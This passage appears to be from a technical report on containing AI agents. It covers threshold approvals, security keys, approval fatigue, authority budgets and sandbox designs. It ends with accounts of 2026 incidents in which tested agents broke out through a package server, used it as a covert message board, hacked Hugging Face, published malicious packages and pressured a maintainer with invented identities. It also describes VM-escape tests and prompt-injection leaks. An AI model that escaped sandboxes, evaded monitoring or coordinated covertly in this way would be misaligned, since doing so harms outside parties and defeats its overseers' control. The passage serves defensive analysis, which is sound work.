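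P = Σ C(N,k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N−k), for k from M to N.

C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k holders out of N. The rest of each term is the probability that those k holders are in the state and the others are not.

Take three of seven, and suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of compromising each holder. There are 35 ways to choose three holders, so the chance of compromising exactly three is 35 × 0.05³ × 0.95⁴, or about 0.36%. Adding the cases with four or more gives about 0.4%. If each holder is available 90% of the time, the same formula shows that at least three can attend about 99.98% of the time. Other thresholds give very different results:

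| Holders required | Attacker compromises enough | Enough are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 30% | almost always |
| 3 of 7 | 0.4% | 99.98% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.0006% | 97.4% |
| 7 of 7 | less than one in a billion | 48% |

Requiring all seven keyholders is extremely secure but usually fails. Requiring any one of the seven is less secure than having a single keyholder, because an attacker has seven people to try. Three of seven suits a quarterly ceremony. IANA requires five of seven for the root key's backup, which ICANN hopes never to need.

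The backup rule works through secret sharing. IANA splits the key that encrypts the backup into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. In a simpler version that needs two shares, the secret is the number where a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each holder gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the secret, but a holder with only one point can't narrow down the secret, because a line through that point could cross the axis anywhere. A scheme that needs five shares uses a curve that takes five points to determine. No program has to count the holders, so there is no check for an attacker to switch off.

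The results in the table depend on the holders failing independently, but in practice they often fail together. Suppose each holder still has a separate 5% risk of compromise, but there is also a 1% chance that a single event compromises all seven, such as a flaw in the cards they all use. The attacker's chance of success rises from about 0.4% to 1.4%. The effect on availability is proportionally much larger. If each holder is otherwise available 90% of the time, but there is also a 1% chance that something keeps all seven away, the chance of failure rises from about 1 in 5,700 to about 1 in 98.

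The pandemic was an event of this kind. ICANN had chosen officers from different countries to make conspiracy unlikely, and border closures then kept most of them away at the same time. Davies called this dispersal "basically your worst enemy" in such an emergency. The jammed safe was another shared failure, because the HSM would have been out of reach even if every officer had been in the room with a key.

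The 0.4% figure also covers only the keyholders, so it doesn't estimate the security of the real root key, which depends on everything around them as well. An attacker who corrupted three officers would have three deposit-box keys, but would still need to get into the building and the safes and open the administrator's half of each lock. Insiders with a drill might be able to open the boxes without any officer's key.

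Independence would be especially hard to achieve if the keyholders were AI systems. Seven copies of one model have the same weaknesses, so an input that deceives one will probably deceive the rest, and requiring three approvals adds little protection. Human keyholders avoid this problem only if they judge each request independently. If all seven rely on the same AI-written summary of a request, an error in that summary can mislead them all.

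## Requiring a person to confirm an agent's actions

Keyholders at a root key ceremony have a script, witnesses and several hours to sign one file. A person supervising an AI agent may instead see a new request every few seconds, with a button to allow each one and little time to understand it.

### What a touch proves

A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a USB port, that stores cryptographic keys and uses them only when somebody touches it. The rules for using one with a website come from W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium. When a user enrols the device with a service, it creates a pair of linked keys. The private one stays on the device, and the service stores the public one. W3C designed the system for logins, but a service can also use it to confirm a single action:

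1. The service generates a random number, called a challenge, and records which action it belongs to.
2. The browser passes the challenge to the device, along with the address of the site that sent it.
3. The device waits for a touch.
4. It signs the challenge and the address with the private key.
5. The service checks the signature with the public key and, if it is valid, carries out the action.

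Because each challenge is new, nobody can reuse an old signature. An agent that controls the laptop cannot press the button. As with a smart card, though, the agent must also have no access to the machine that checks the signature.

W3C calls the third step a test of user presence, and its result is yes or no. The standard distinguishes this from user verification, such as a PIN or fingerprint, and from user consent, which includes reading and understanding the prompt. A key without a screen cannot test for consent. Its signature is just as valid if the person was distracted by a phone call or thought they were approving something else.

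The standard also allows the signing device to be a program on an ordinary computer, in which case there may be no physical button. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* quotes Dominic Forrest of iProov, who warns that a passkey (a login credential of this kind) cannot show whether a person or the agent authorised something. iProov, which sells face recognition, proposes checking for a live face. This would be better evidence that a person was there, but it wouldn't show that they had read the request.

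### Google's experience with logins

Google began requiring its employees to use security keys in early 2017. In July 2018 it told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that nobody had since tricked any of its more than 85,000 employees into giving away access to their work accounts, an attack known as phishing. Employees had previously used one-time codes from a phone app, which a person can be fooled into typing into a fake site. Google gave no figure for earlier account takeovers, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

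The result is believable because the device does the checking. It signs the address of the requesting site, so a signature collected by a fake site is useless on the real one, even if the employee does not notice the difference. When an agent asks to delete a database, however, the device cannot check whether the deletion is a good idea, so a person has to judge.

### Three approvals and $1.5 billion

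On or about 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. The money was in a "cold" wallet, which Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* describes as one kept offline. At least three people had to approve any transfer, which is a form of M-of-N control. They signed with hardware wallets, which are similar to security keys.

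Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) reconstruct the attack in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The attackers broke into the computer of a developer at Safe, whose web application Bybit used to prepare and approve transfers. They altered the application's behavior only for Bybit. When Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, the application sent a different transaction to their hardware wallets. That transaction replaced the code controlling the cold wallet with the attackers' own, and they then emptied the wallet.

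Nobody had to steal a key or forge a signature. The signers all relied on the same altered application, so they weren't independent in the way that M-of-N control requires. A fourth signer using it would probably have approved the transaction too.

Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, was the last to sign. According to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*, Zhou said that the details on the computer screen looked correct, and admitted that he had not checked the transaction on the hardware wallet's own display. Checking might not have helped, because Rivas and colleagues found that both the genuine and altered requests consisted largely of unreadable data. The most important difference was a field giving the type of operation, which had changed from 0 to 1, but Bybit had legitimately approved a similar operation in January. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the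 $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) calls this "blind signing", because the devices don't show the full meaning of what the user signs.

### A display the computer cannot change

One remedy is a signing device with its own screen, which shows the action in plain words and signs exactly what it shows. Suppose a clerk wants to pay a supplier £500, and malware on the clerk's computer changes the recipient. The device shows the new recipient, and the clerk can refuse to sign. This works only if the clerk reads the screen and knows what it should show.

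The first version of W3C's Web Authentication standard had an optional feature for showing users the details of an action and having them approve it with a key, according to *Revised txAuthSimple extension* (Lindemann, 2024). W3C later dropped the feature, which Rusnak (2021) called a great shame because security keys with screens already existed. A contributor to the discussion *Improved version of extension for Transaction Confirmation* understood that browser makers had not wanted to display text supplied by web pages in the browser's own interface. By 2024, browsers could show the details of a payment and have the user approve it with a key, but Lindemann wrote that they had no equivalent for other actions.

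A small screen can show nearly all of a payment by displaying the amount and recipient. The Bybit transaction was harder to display because it contained one instruction inside another. Some hardware wallets can show a transaction's fields in readable form, but Rivas and colleagues found that the format these wallets use cannot decode nested instructions. They suggested that Bybit could have used a simpler wallet that made only ordinary transfers, because a device could fully describe those transfers.

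That advice is hard to apply to a general-purpose agent, which is useful because it can do so many things. "Run the cleanup script" fits on a small screen, but the script might delete temporary files in one folder and customer records in another. The full script could be hundreds of lines long. A summary would be easier to read, but the person would have to trust whatever wrote it. If the agent wrote the summary, a secure screen would display it unaltered even if it misdescribed what the script would do.

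For simpler decisions, a phone can serve as the second screen. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) describes an agent that finds a flight overnight and holds the fare. In the morning the customer sees the airline, times and total price on a phone and approves the purchase there. A phone is easier to compromise than a dedicated device, and it gives no protection if the agent can also operate it.

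### How often people click "allow"

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for permission before changing files, running commands or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, and their attention began to slip within weeks, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%.

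Most of the requests were probably harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier, which reviews each command in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

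The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing prompts with its classifier. People protecting their own work may do better, but they would have to do several times better to catch even half of the dangerous commands.

Adding the human reviewers to the classifier would have raised the number of commands blocked only from 937 to 943. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, the classifier missed 7% of a set of attacks designed by the safety company Apollo Research. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

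NIST's *Back to the Future* calls the problem "consent fatigue" and compares it to a known attack in which the attacker repeatedly sends login requests to the victim's phone until the victim approves one. An agent that asks too many questions can unintentionally wear people down in the same way.

People seem to pay more attention to larger decisions. When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time. Some of those rejections must be about how to do the job rather than safety, but they show that people are reading the plans.

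### The time it takes

Even a reviewer who never got tired would struggle to keep up. Suppose that one person had to approve 17,600 actions, a figure from the agent escapes of 2026, and spent ten seconds on each:

17,600 × 10 seconds = 176,000 seconds, or about 49 hours.

At ten seconds per command, the job would take more than six eight-hour days without a break. Ten seconds is not long to assess an unfamiliar command, and at a minute each the job would take about 293 hours.

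Anthropic reduced the number of permission prompts by 84% by putting Claude Code in a sandbox, where it could work freely on permitted files but had no network access by default. The same reduction here would leave about 2,800 approvals, which would take nearly eight hours at ten seconds each. If only one action in 100 needed approval, the reviewer could spend a minute on each and finish in about three hours.

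### Choosing what to confirm

Confirming every action makes sense when an agent does only a few consequential things a day, such as preparing payments for a clerk to release. If the agent is busy, harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention before a dangerous one arrives.

Asking a person to confirm only irreversible actions saves their attention for the decisions that need it most. Somebody first has to identify those actions, and the name of a command is a poor guide. Deleting a file is reversible if there is a backup, but sending an email is not. Leaks are especially easy to miss because reading a confidential file changes nothing, yet once the agent has sent the contents to an outsider, nobody can take them back.

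A third approach is to limit the total amount an agent can do on its own. In *AI Infrastructure Needs Authority Budgets Before Agents Get the Keys*, Tsipursky defines an "authority budget" as the most power an agent can exercise before it needs a person's approval. For example, an agent managing a network might read measurements and recommend changes, but need approval to alter routing, reset passwords or spend money. Tsipursky would also make permissions expire.

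Budgets are particularly useful against harm that builds up through small steps. Suppose a company requires approval for any payment over £50. An agent could make 100 payments of £49 and spend £4,900 without asking anyone. A total limit of £200 a day would stop it after four payments that day.

Several groups are writing standards for granting this kind of permission in advance. Most apps that connect to a person's online account use OAuth, which gives them access without the password. IETF's *Authorization use cases* (2026) explains that OAuth mainly assumes the user is present and approves a fixed list of permissions at the start. An agent may not know at the start what it will need. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind security-key standards, set up a working group on how users delegate actions to agents. It is also developing payment standards from two existing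 designs, one by Google and one by Mastercard. According to Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, Google's design sets out how a user gives consent and delegates authority, and Mastercard's turns that consent into evidence others can verify.

Most of this work is unfinished. In August 2026, NIST described FIDO's efforts to issue credentials to agents as in their early phases, and NCCoE's page for NIST's own project, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still includes a request for comments. Meta and the AI company Sierra published a first draft of a separate protocol in October. Descope's product, which supports that draft, can let a shopping agent place orders while blocking its access to the customer's account settings and payment methods.

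### Harmless steps that add up

A limit works well for money because payments can be added together. Information is harder to limit this way. A cap of one megabyte a day would stop an agent from copying a large database, but not from sending out a 256-bit encryption key, which is only 32 bytes.

A flaw in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, shows how permitted steps can combine into a leak. The agent ran in a virtual machine and could contact only approved internet addresses, one of which belonged to Anthropic. Someone outside the company reported that a malicious file in the user's folder could instruct the agent to read other files and upload them to an attacker's Anthropic account. The agent was allowed to read the folder and contact Anthropic, so neither step broke a rule. Asking a person to approve each step might not have helped, since both looked routine.

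Anthropic fixed the flaw by blocking requests to its servers that used anyone else's credentials. The fix required no input from the user, but it covers only that route. Reviewing a whole plan gives a person a better chance of noticing a dangerous combination of steps, as long as the plan includes the steps that matter and the agent follows it.

The problem is worse with several agents, because each can do part of a job that none of them has permission to do alone. Tsipursky warns that agents sharing credentials, tools and information can have more power than any one permission screen shows. Forrest says some people already have more than a hundred agents working for them. If each of 100 agents can spend £200 a day, together they can spend £20,000 a day. Any spending limit therefore has to apply to the whole group, and the program that tracks the total has to be on a machine that none of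 the agents can alter.

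## Separate hardware for running agents

A spending limit is only as reliable as the program that enforces it. In many agent systems, that program is a supervisor, which checks the agent's requests against a policy before carrying them out. An agent that takes over the supervisor can ignore the policy and alter the log. How hard the supervisor is to take over depends largely on what it shares with the agent.

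### Where the boundary can go

A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine. Containers on the same computer share a kernel, the core of the operating system, so a single kernel flaw can expose a supervisor running in a separate container. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents have already escaped from containers by exploiting bugs and careless settings.

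A virtual machine has its own kernel. The supervisor usually runs on the host, the physical computer underneath, and an agent inside the virtual machine has to get through the virtualisation software to reach it. Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed* describes a move towards "microVMs", which have separate kernels but can be used much like containers by developers.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a processor whose memory the hardware protects from the rest of the machine, including its operating system. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares six kinds of TEE. Intel's SGX protects selected parts of an application, while newer designs from Intel, AMD and Arm protect a whole virtual machine. NVIDIA's version extends the protection to a graphics processor's memory.

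Trusted execution environments (TEEs) mainly keep outsiders from reading or altering what is inside, whereas containing an agent means protecting what is outside from the agent. Forough and colleagues describe a design that puts the agent, its credentials and its policy checks in one TEE. This protects all three from the cloud provider, but an agent that takes control of the TEE also gains control of the credentials and the checks. Containing the agent therefore requires running its supervisor in a separate TEE.

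The supervisor can also run on a separate processor in the server's network card, or on another computer altogether.

| Boundary | What the agent shares with its supervisor | What the operator has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Kernel, processor and memory | The kernel and the container's settings |
| Virtual machine | Host computer and virtualisation software | The virtualisation software and the host's kernel |
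| Two TEEs | Processor and a block of memory | The processor, its firmware and the supervisor's software |
| Network processor | Server's power supply and internal connections | The network processor and its software, and the absence of another way out |
| Separate computer | A network link | The software that handles messages on the link, and the absence of another way out |

### Testing an ordinary virtual machine

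Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), published in August, describes a test of GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model built for security work. A researcher at the company told the model to break out of an ordinary virtual machine and read a file on the host. The researcher made this harder after each round:

- On the machine as it was, the agent crashed the host after about an hour. It had written its own attack on a flaw that had been public for a few weeks.
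- After the researcher installed every available update, the agent escaped by combining two flaws whose fixes had not reached that version of Linux. Nobody had labelled one of those fixes as a security matter.
- The researcher then rebuilt the virtualisation software from the latest source code. The agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped again, using three previously unknown flaws and one that the host's version of Linux had yet to fix.

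Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but the first was only a crash. Like the agents in OpenAI's signalling test, the agent was following instructions, so the result is evidence only of its ability to escape.

Some conditions helped the agent. It ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine from there, and the researcher restarted the computer whenever it froze. In ordinary use, an operator who investigated the crashes might have stopped the attack. The host also had some processor protections turned off. The agent tried to exploit this but found the method too unreliable, so the missing protections don't explain the result.

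One test on one computer is enough to show that nobody should rely on an ordinary virtual machine to contain a model with these skills, though it can't show how often such attacks succeed. The security writer Bruce Schneier endorsed this conclusion about virtual machines in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026), without adding a test of his own.

The agent did worse against Firecracker, a microVM system with fewer features to attack. It froze the machine but did not escape, though Trail of Bits thought it might have with more time. The company recommends such stripped-down systems, along with fast updates, active monitoring, time limits and a clean environment for each job.

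### Airlock

In the final escape, the agent attacked the host's kernel and the software that supplies a virtual machine with its network connection and other devices. Airlock, a design from Imperial College London and Microsoft published in November 2026, takes most of that software out of the agent's reach. It puts the agent and its supervisor in two virtual machines, each protected by its own TEE. It works as follows:

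1. The user lists the internet addresses the agent may contact and the files it may read or change. The user also gives the supervisor any passwords or keys the job requires.
2. Trusted firmware checks that both virtual machines started with the expected software and name each other as partners. It sets up a block of memory that only those two can use, and stops the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. Neither machine can change this arrangement afterwards.
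3. The supervisor has the agent started in its own virtual machine, which has no independent network connection or disk.
4. When the agent wants a web page, its request travels through the shared memory. The supervisor checks the request against the policy, opens the connection itself and relays the data.
5. If the site needs a password, the agent supplies a fake one. The supervisor substitutes the real one, but only in requests to approved addresses.
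6. File requests take the same route. The supervisor's machine controls the disk and refuses anything the policy doesn't allow.
7. The supervisor's machine logs these operations and copies the log to a remote ledger, which accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection cannot open until the ledger has recorded it.

An agent that takes over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel, can send any request it likes, but the supervisor still decides which ones to carry out. If the agent also took over the host, it still could not read the supervisor's memory, so it could not get the real passwords. If it took over the supervisor, the policy would no longer protect anything, but the ledger would still hold the earlier records, except perhaps the last few seconds of file activity and some minor network requests.

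The supervisor is the obvious target because it has to process whatever the agent sends. Its virtual machine contains a complete Linux kernel along with the policy and logging software, and a flaw in any part that handles requests could let the agent in. The processor can sign a statement of which software the machine started with, a process called attestation. This would reveal a substituted supervisor, but not one the agent took over after startup.

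### Speed and exclusions

When Abdollahi and colleagues built their prototype, no processor on sale had the Arm security features that Airlock needs. They used a small development board that imitated those features in software, so their timings are approximate. They measured speed but did not test the design against attacks by a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber.

The two virtual machines signal each other whenever data is waiting. A signal and its reply took a median of 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 for an existing method that goes through the host. For large transfers, throughput was 51–70% lower than between two programs inside the same virtual machine. That is a demanding comparison, because those programs have no hardware boundary between them. Even the slowest result, 4.1 gigabits per second, was faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card.

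Airlock raised the average time across 12 typical agent tasks from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds, or 7%. Work done on the board took a third longer, but the agent spent over 70% of each task waiting for a model that ran elsewhere. Adding the remote ledger brought the average to 95 seconds, 11% above the original time. These averages are rough because the agent took different steps each time. Disk-heavy tasks finished 4% sooner with Airlock.

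If the figures hold on real hardware, speed is not a strong reason to leave the supervisor exposed. The design has other limits, however:

- Physical attacks are excluded, so Airlock offers no guarantee against somebody who tampers with the machine.
- The host can still slow or stop both virtual machines.
- An agent can misuse a service it has permission to contact. A supervisor that checked only addresses would have allowed the Claude Cowork leak, for example.
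- Some covert channels remain, because both virtual machines still share a processor with the host.

### Moving the supervisor to the network card

Putting the supervisor on a different chip removes much of that sharing. A data processing unit (DPU) is a network device with its own processor and software. It can inspect and block a server's traffic without relying on the server's operating system. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a future Airlock could move its policy checks to a DPU.

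NVIDIA already offers a design of this kind, the Open Agent Safety Platform, described in Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026). The company said it developed the platform partly in response to reports of agents escaping from test environments. The platform includes OpenShell, the open-source supervisor software that Airlock adapts, and Sentry, a monitor that runs on NVIDIA's BlueField-4 DPU.

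An agent usually consists of a program on one machine and a model on another. The program sends the model a record of what has happened, and the model returns the next step. In one of NVIDIA's server designs, the BlueField is on the path between them, so Sentry can monitor the exchange and cut it off. A script that the agent had already started might keep running, but it could not adapt to later events without the model.

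NVIDIA says in *Advancing AI Infrastructure for Agentic AI with NVIDIA DOCA In-Silicon Security* that attackers who control a server cannot tamper with or bypass the rules its BlueField DPU enforces. This is plausible for network traffic if the DPU is the server's only connection, but a forgotten maintenance port or a second network card would let traffic bypass it. The DPU also can't stop an agent from deleting files on the server's own disk.

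NVIDIA (2026) also claims that Sentry contains threats "in milliseconds". HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* finds few details behind the claim and notes that Sentry runs only on NVIDIA's own servers. Even if the figure is right, fast containment helps only against some kinds of theft. A one-gigabit connection carries 125,000 bytes in a millisecond. Cutting it off that quickly would protect nearly all of a large database, but a 32-byte encryption key would already have been sent. To protect the key, the DPU needs a rule that blocks the connection before it opens.

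The German technology site Hardwareluxx, in *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, leaves open whether Sentry can reliably recognise every unwanted action, since that depends on how well the operator sets the rules and the monitor identifies bad behaviour. It also points out that the same company supplies the agent's hardware and the hardware that monitors it. A flaw common to both could defeat the separation, so a cautious operator might add a firewall from another manufacturer outside the server.

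### Giving a personal agent its own computer

Some people run a personal agent on a spare computer to protect the files on their main one. If the agent runs a destructive command, it damages a machine that the owner can wipe and set up again. Forough and colleagues cite an evaluation in which more than 75% of malicious shell commands succeeded against agents that had no isolation.

The spare computer offers much less protection if the owner gives it internet access and all their passwords. If an agent runs on an old laptop that is logged in to its owner's email, bank and online photo storage, a stranger could send an email with hidden instructions that cause the agent to forward the owner's tax records, delete the photos or send a payment. The agent can do all this without escaping the laptop, because these accounts are on other companies' servers, which accept the owner's password from any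 computer. Access to email is especially dangerous because many websites send password-reset links there.

The EchoLeak attack, disclosed in 2025, could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak sensitive data through a single malicious email, without the user clicking anything. Moving the user's side of the assistant to a spare laptop would not have helped, because the assistant could still have read both the email and the data.

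For this kind of harm, a container with no passwords is a better safeguard than a separate computer with all of the owner's passwords. An owner who wants both protections can give the agent its own email account, copies of only the files it needs, and a prepaid card with a small balance. Connecting the laptop to a guest Wi-Fi network also helps isolate it from other devices in the house. These limits make the agent less useful, because it cannot search the owner's old messages or rearrange appointments without help.

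Companies can automate some of these precautions. NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* proposes moving agents off employees' devices and into managed virtual machines. The machines block outgoing connections by default and require a person to approve any action that changes something. A second phase adds software that uses passwords on the agent's behalf without revealing them to it, much as Airlock's supervisor does. Most of the protection comes from these restrictions rather than from the choice of machine.

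### Limits built into scientific instruments

Some agents need direct access to equipment that they could damage. The Advanced Photon Source, at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, produces intense X-rays for research, and its staff have used AI agents to help run some of the instruments. In *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, Du, Yin and colleagues (2026) advise treating such an agent as a "fallible operator" and keeping the safety limits outside its control.

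Suppose a detector stands 30 millimetres from a sample. The staff could instruct the agent never to move the sample more than 25 millimetres, but the agent might misread the instruction or confuse millimetres with centimetres. A limit in the motor's firmware stops the motor at 25 millimetres whatever command the agent sends.

Du and colleagues recommend such limits for distance, speed, acceleration and X-ray exposure. They also recommend interlocks, which block an action unless certain conditions hold. For example, an interlock can keep an X-ray shutter closed while a detector is in an unsafe position. Both the limits and the interlocks belong in firmware or the instrument's control system where possible, and otherwise in fixed program code that checks each command. A command outside the limits should fail before it reaches the equipment, and a human operator should always be able to take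 over.

A gateway between the agent's computer and the control system adds another barrier. By default, it lets the agent read selected measurements but change nothing, and staff enable only the controls each task requires. Because the gateway is outside the agent's computer, an agent that rewrites its own tools still cannot give itself more access. Du and colleagues also want a lock that lets only one person or program operate an instrument at a time, because two commands that are sensible on their own can conflict.

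These recommendations are based on running agents on real instruments, not on tests in which an agent tried to defeat the limits. A limit in firmware also gives no protection if the agent can replace the firmware, which was the danger with the Triconex safety controllers. The gateway therefore has to block firmware updates as well as unsafe movements.

Harm can build up through permitted commands, as it can through small payments. An agent limited to one-second exposures could ruin a delicate sample by repeating them, unless the control system keeps a running total for each sample. Some harm, such as overwriting the only copy of a dataset, is hard to express as a number. Du and colleagues recommend that a person approve each consequential or irreversible action.

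## How AI agents got out of test environments in 2026

In the summer of 2026, four organisations disclosed that AI agents under test had acted against real people or companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Only OpenAI's agents broke through a barrier. Anthropic's and Meta's models used internet connections left open by mistake, and AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose. All four cases involved tests of hacking skill, and the testers had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see what they could do.

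### The one service the agents could reach

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises in which an agent attacks a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes on OpenAI's research computers. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), each agent had a usable computer, and separate controls were meant to block connections to unapproved destinations and record what the agent did on the network.

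Many tasks required software packages, ready-made code that programmers download instead of writing their own. OpenAI did not want every sandbox contacting public download sites, so it ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package server made by JFrog. If an agent requested a package that Artifactory didn't have, Artifactory fetched it from the internet. This setup reduced outside connections and made downloads more reliable.

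When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident on 21 July, it called the environment "highly isolated", and a week later it added that the agents had no direct internet access. But *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that Artifactory did have internet access, so the agents were only one machine away from it. The agents' link to Artifactory was filtered, and its weak point was Artifactory itself, which they were permitted to reach.

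Artifactory also connected the agents to each other. Many sandboxes used the same server and login, so one agent could leave a file there for another to read, which Lampson would have called a storage channel.

### Two months of warnings

The trouble began in training runs, before the ExploitGym tests. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach, so it tried to make Artifactory, the package server, fetch them. The attempt failed but left a file on the server. On 12 May another agent, also missing a file, left a note there asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, using the server to exchange messages.

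By 26 May, agents had sent requests to the wider internet through Artifactory. Other agents misused a separate service that gave some training runs limited web access, and set up a relay on an outside website. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who later led the incident response did not know how significant these findings were.

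On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day because something was scanning the research network. Staff traced the scanning to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other machines. The on-call team advised that the test did not have to stop.

The agents overloaded the server until it failed late on 4 July. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had taken it over, and rebuilt it. They removed the shared login from new work, blocked the flaw they knew about and restricted the kinds of request that agents could make. However, the rebuilt server could still contact the internet. Cyber tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back online at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

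OpenAI had fixed a flaw in the server but left in place the connection that made such flaws dangerous. The fix would have been reasonable against an intruder who knew only one exploit, but these agents could search for another, and they found one within about a day.

### From the package server to Hugging Face

On 9 July two agents separately took full control of the virtual machine that contained their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet directly, but OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked it. It instead used a previously unknown flaw to get out through Artifactory, the package server. The network controls didn't stop this because they allowed traffic to that server.

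The agents reasoned that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to their exercises. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents used stolen credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on 41 of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to administrator-level control across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

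Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI agent system had been responsible, but that the company did not know whose it was. Its later reconstruction covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to an extract quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. That is an average of one every 22 seconds. The figure includes only the actions investigators could recover, and most of them failed, as Fortune (2026) reports. Adrien Carreira, who worked on the reconstruction, noted that whenever the agent issued a destructive cloud command, it used a setting that only simulates the result.

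The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the correct flag by cheating, but they had read that the test also checked how an agent found it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert about activity on the company's own network, where agents gained administrator control of a research cluster that day. Staff began shutting down the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. OpenAI then cut the sandboxes off from Artifactory and later removed Artifactory from that environment.

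### A connection nobody meant to leave open

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It began on 23 July, stopped all its cyber tests the same day, and had identified three incidents by the next day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that all three happened in test environments run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told its model, Claude, that there was no internet access, but there was, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

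- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library for the Python language. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems.
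- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

None of the models had to get past a barrier to reach the internet. In August, Anthropic found records of a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious.

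In early August, Meta confirmed to Fortune (2026) that one of its models had exploited a security flaw after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, compromised an outside target. Irregular told Reuters, in a report carried by Shepparton News, that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed, and that the model had not escaped its sandbox. In a letter to Meta's chief executive, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned the company's sandboxing, real-time monitoring and rules for testing models with reduced safeguards.

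Two competing companies had the same failure because they had hired the same tester. Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to verify that the test environment is isolated before each evaluation. A tester can easily do the most basic check by trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox and cancelling the run if it loads.

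### Internet access granted on purpose

AISI was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools and the test would better reflect what a human attacker could do. In ten of the runs, agents went beyond what the testers had intended. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most were part of one long effort by a single agent.

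That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Another agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left.

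The virtual machines kept the agents separate from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of them. The agents used a permitted connection for purposes nobody had approved. AISI acknowledged that it had not explicitly told them not to. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. The runs took place in the week after OpenAI's disclosure, which shows that a tester can overlook a risk even when it is already in the news.

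### What separation would have stopped

The table covers only harm to outsiders. The one-way link is assumed to point inward, so testers could send files to the agents but nothing could come back.

| Case | What went wrong | Air gap | One-way link | Packages loaded in advance | Manual disconnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents broke a boundary | Would have prevented it | Would have prevented it | Enough only if the package server also went offline | Could have prevented it after the June or early July alerts |
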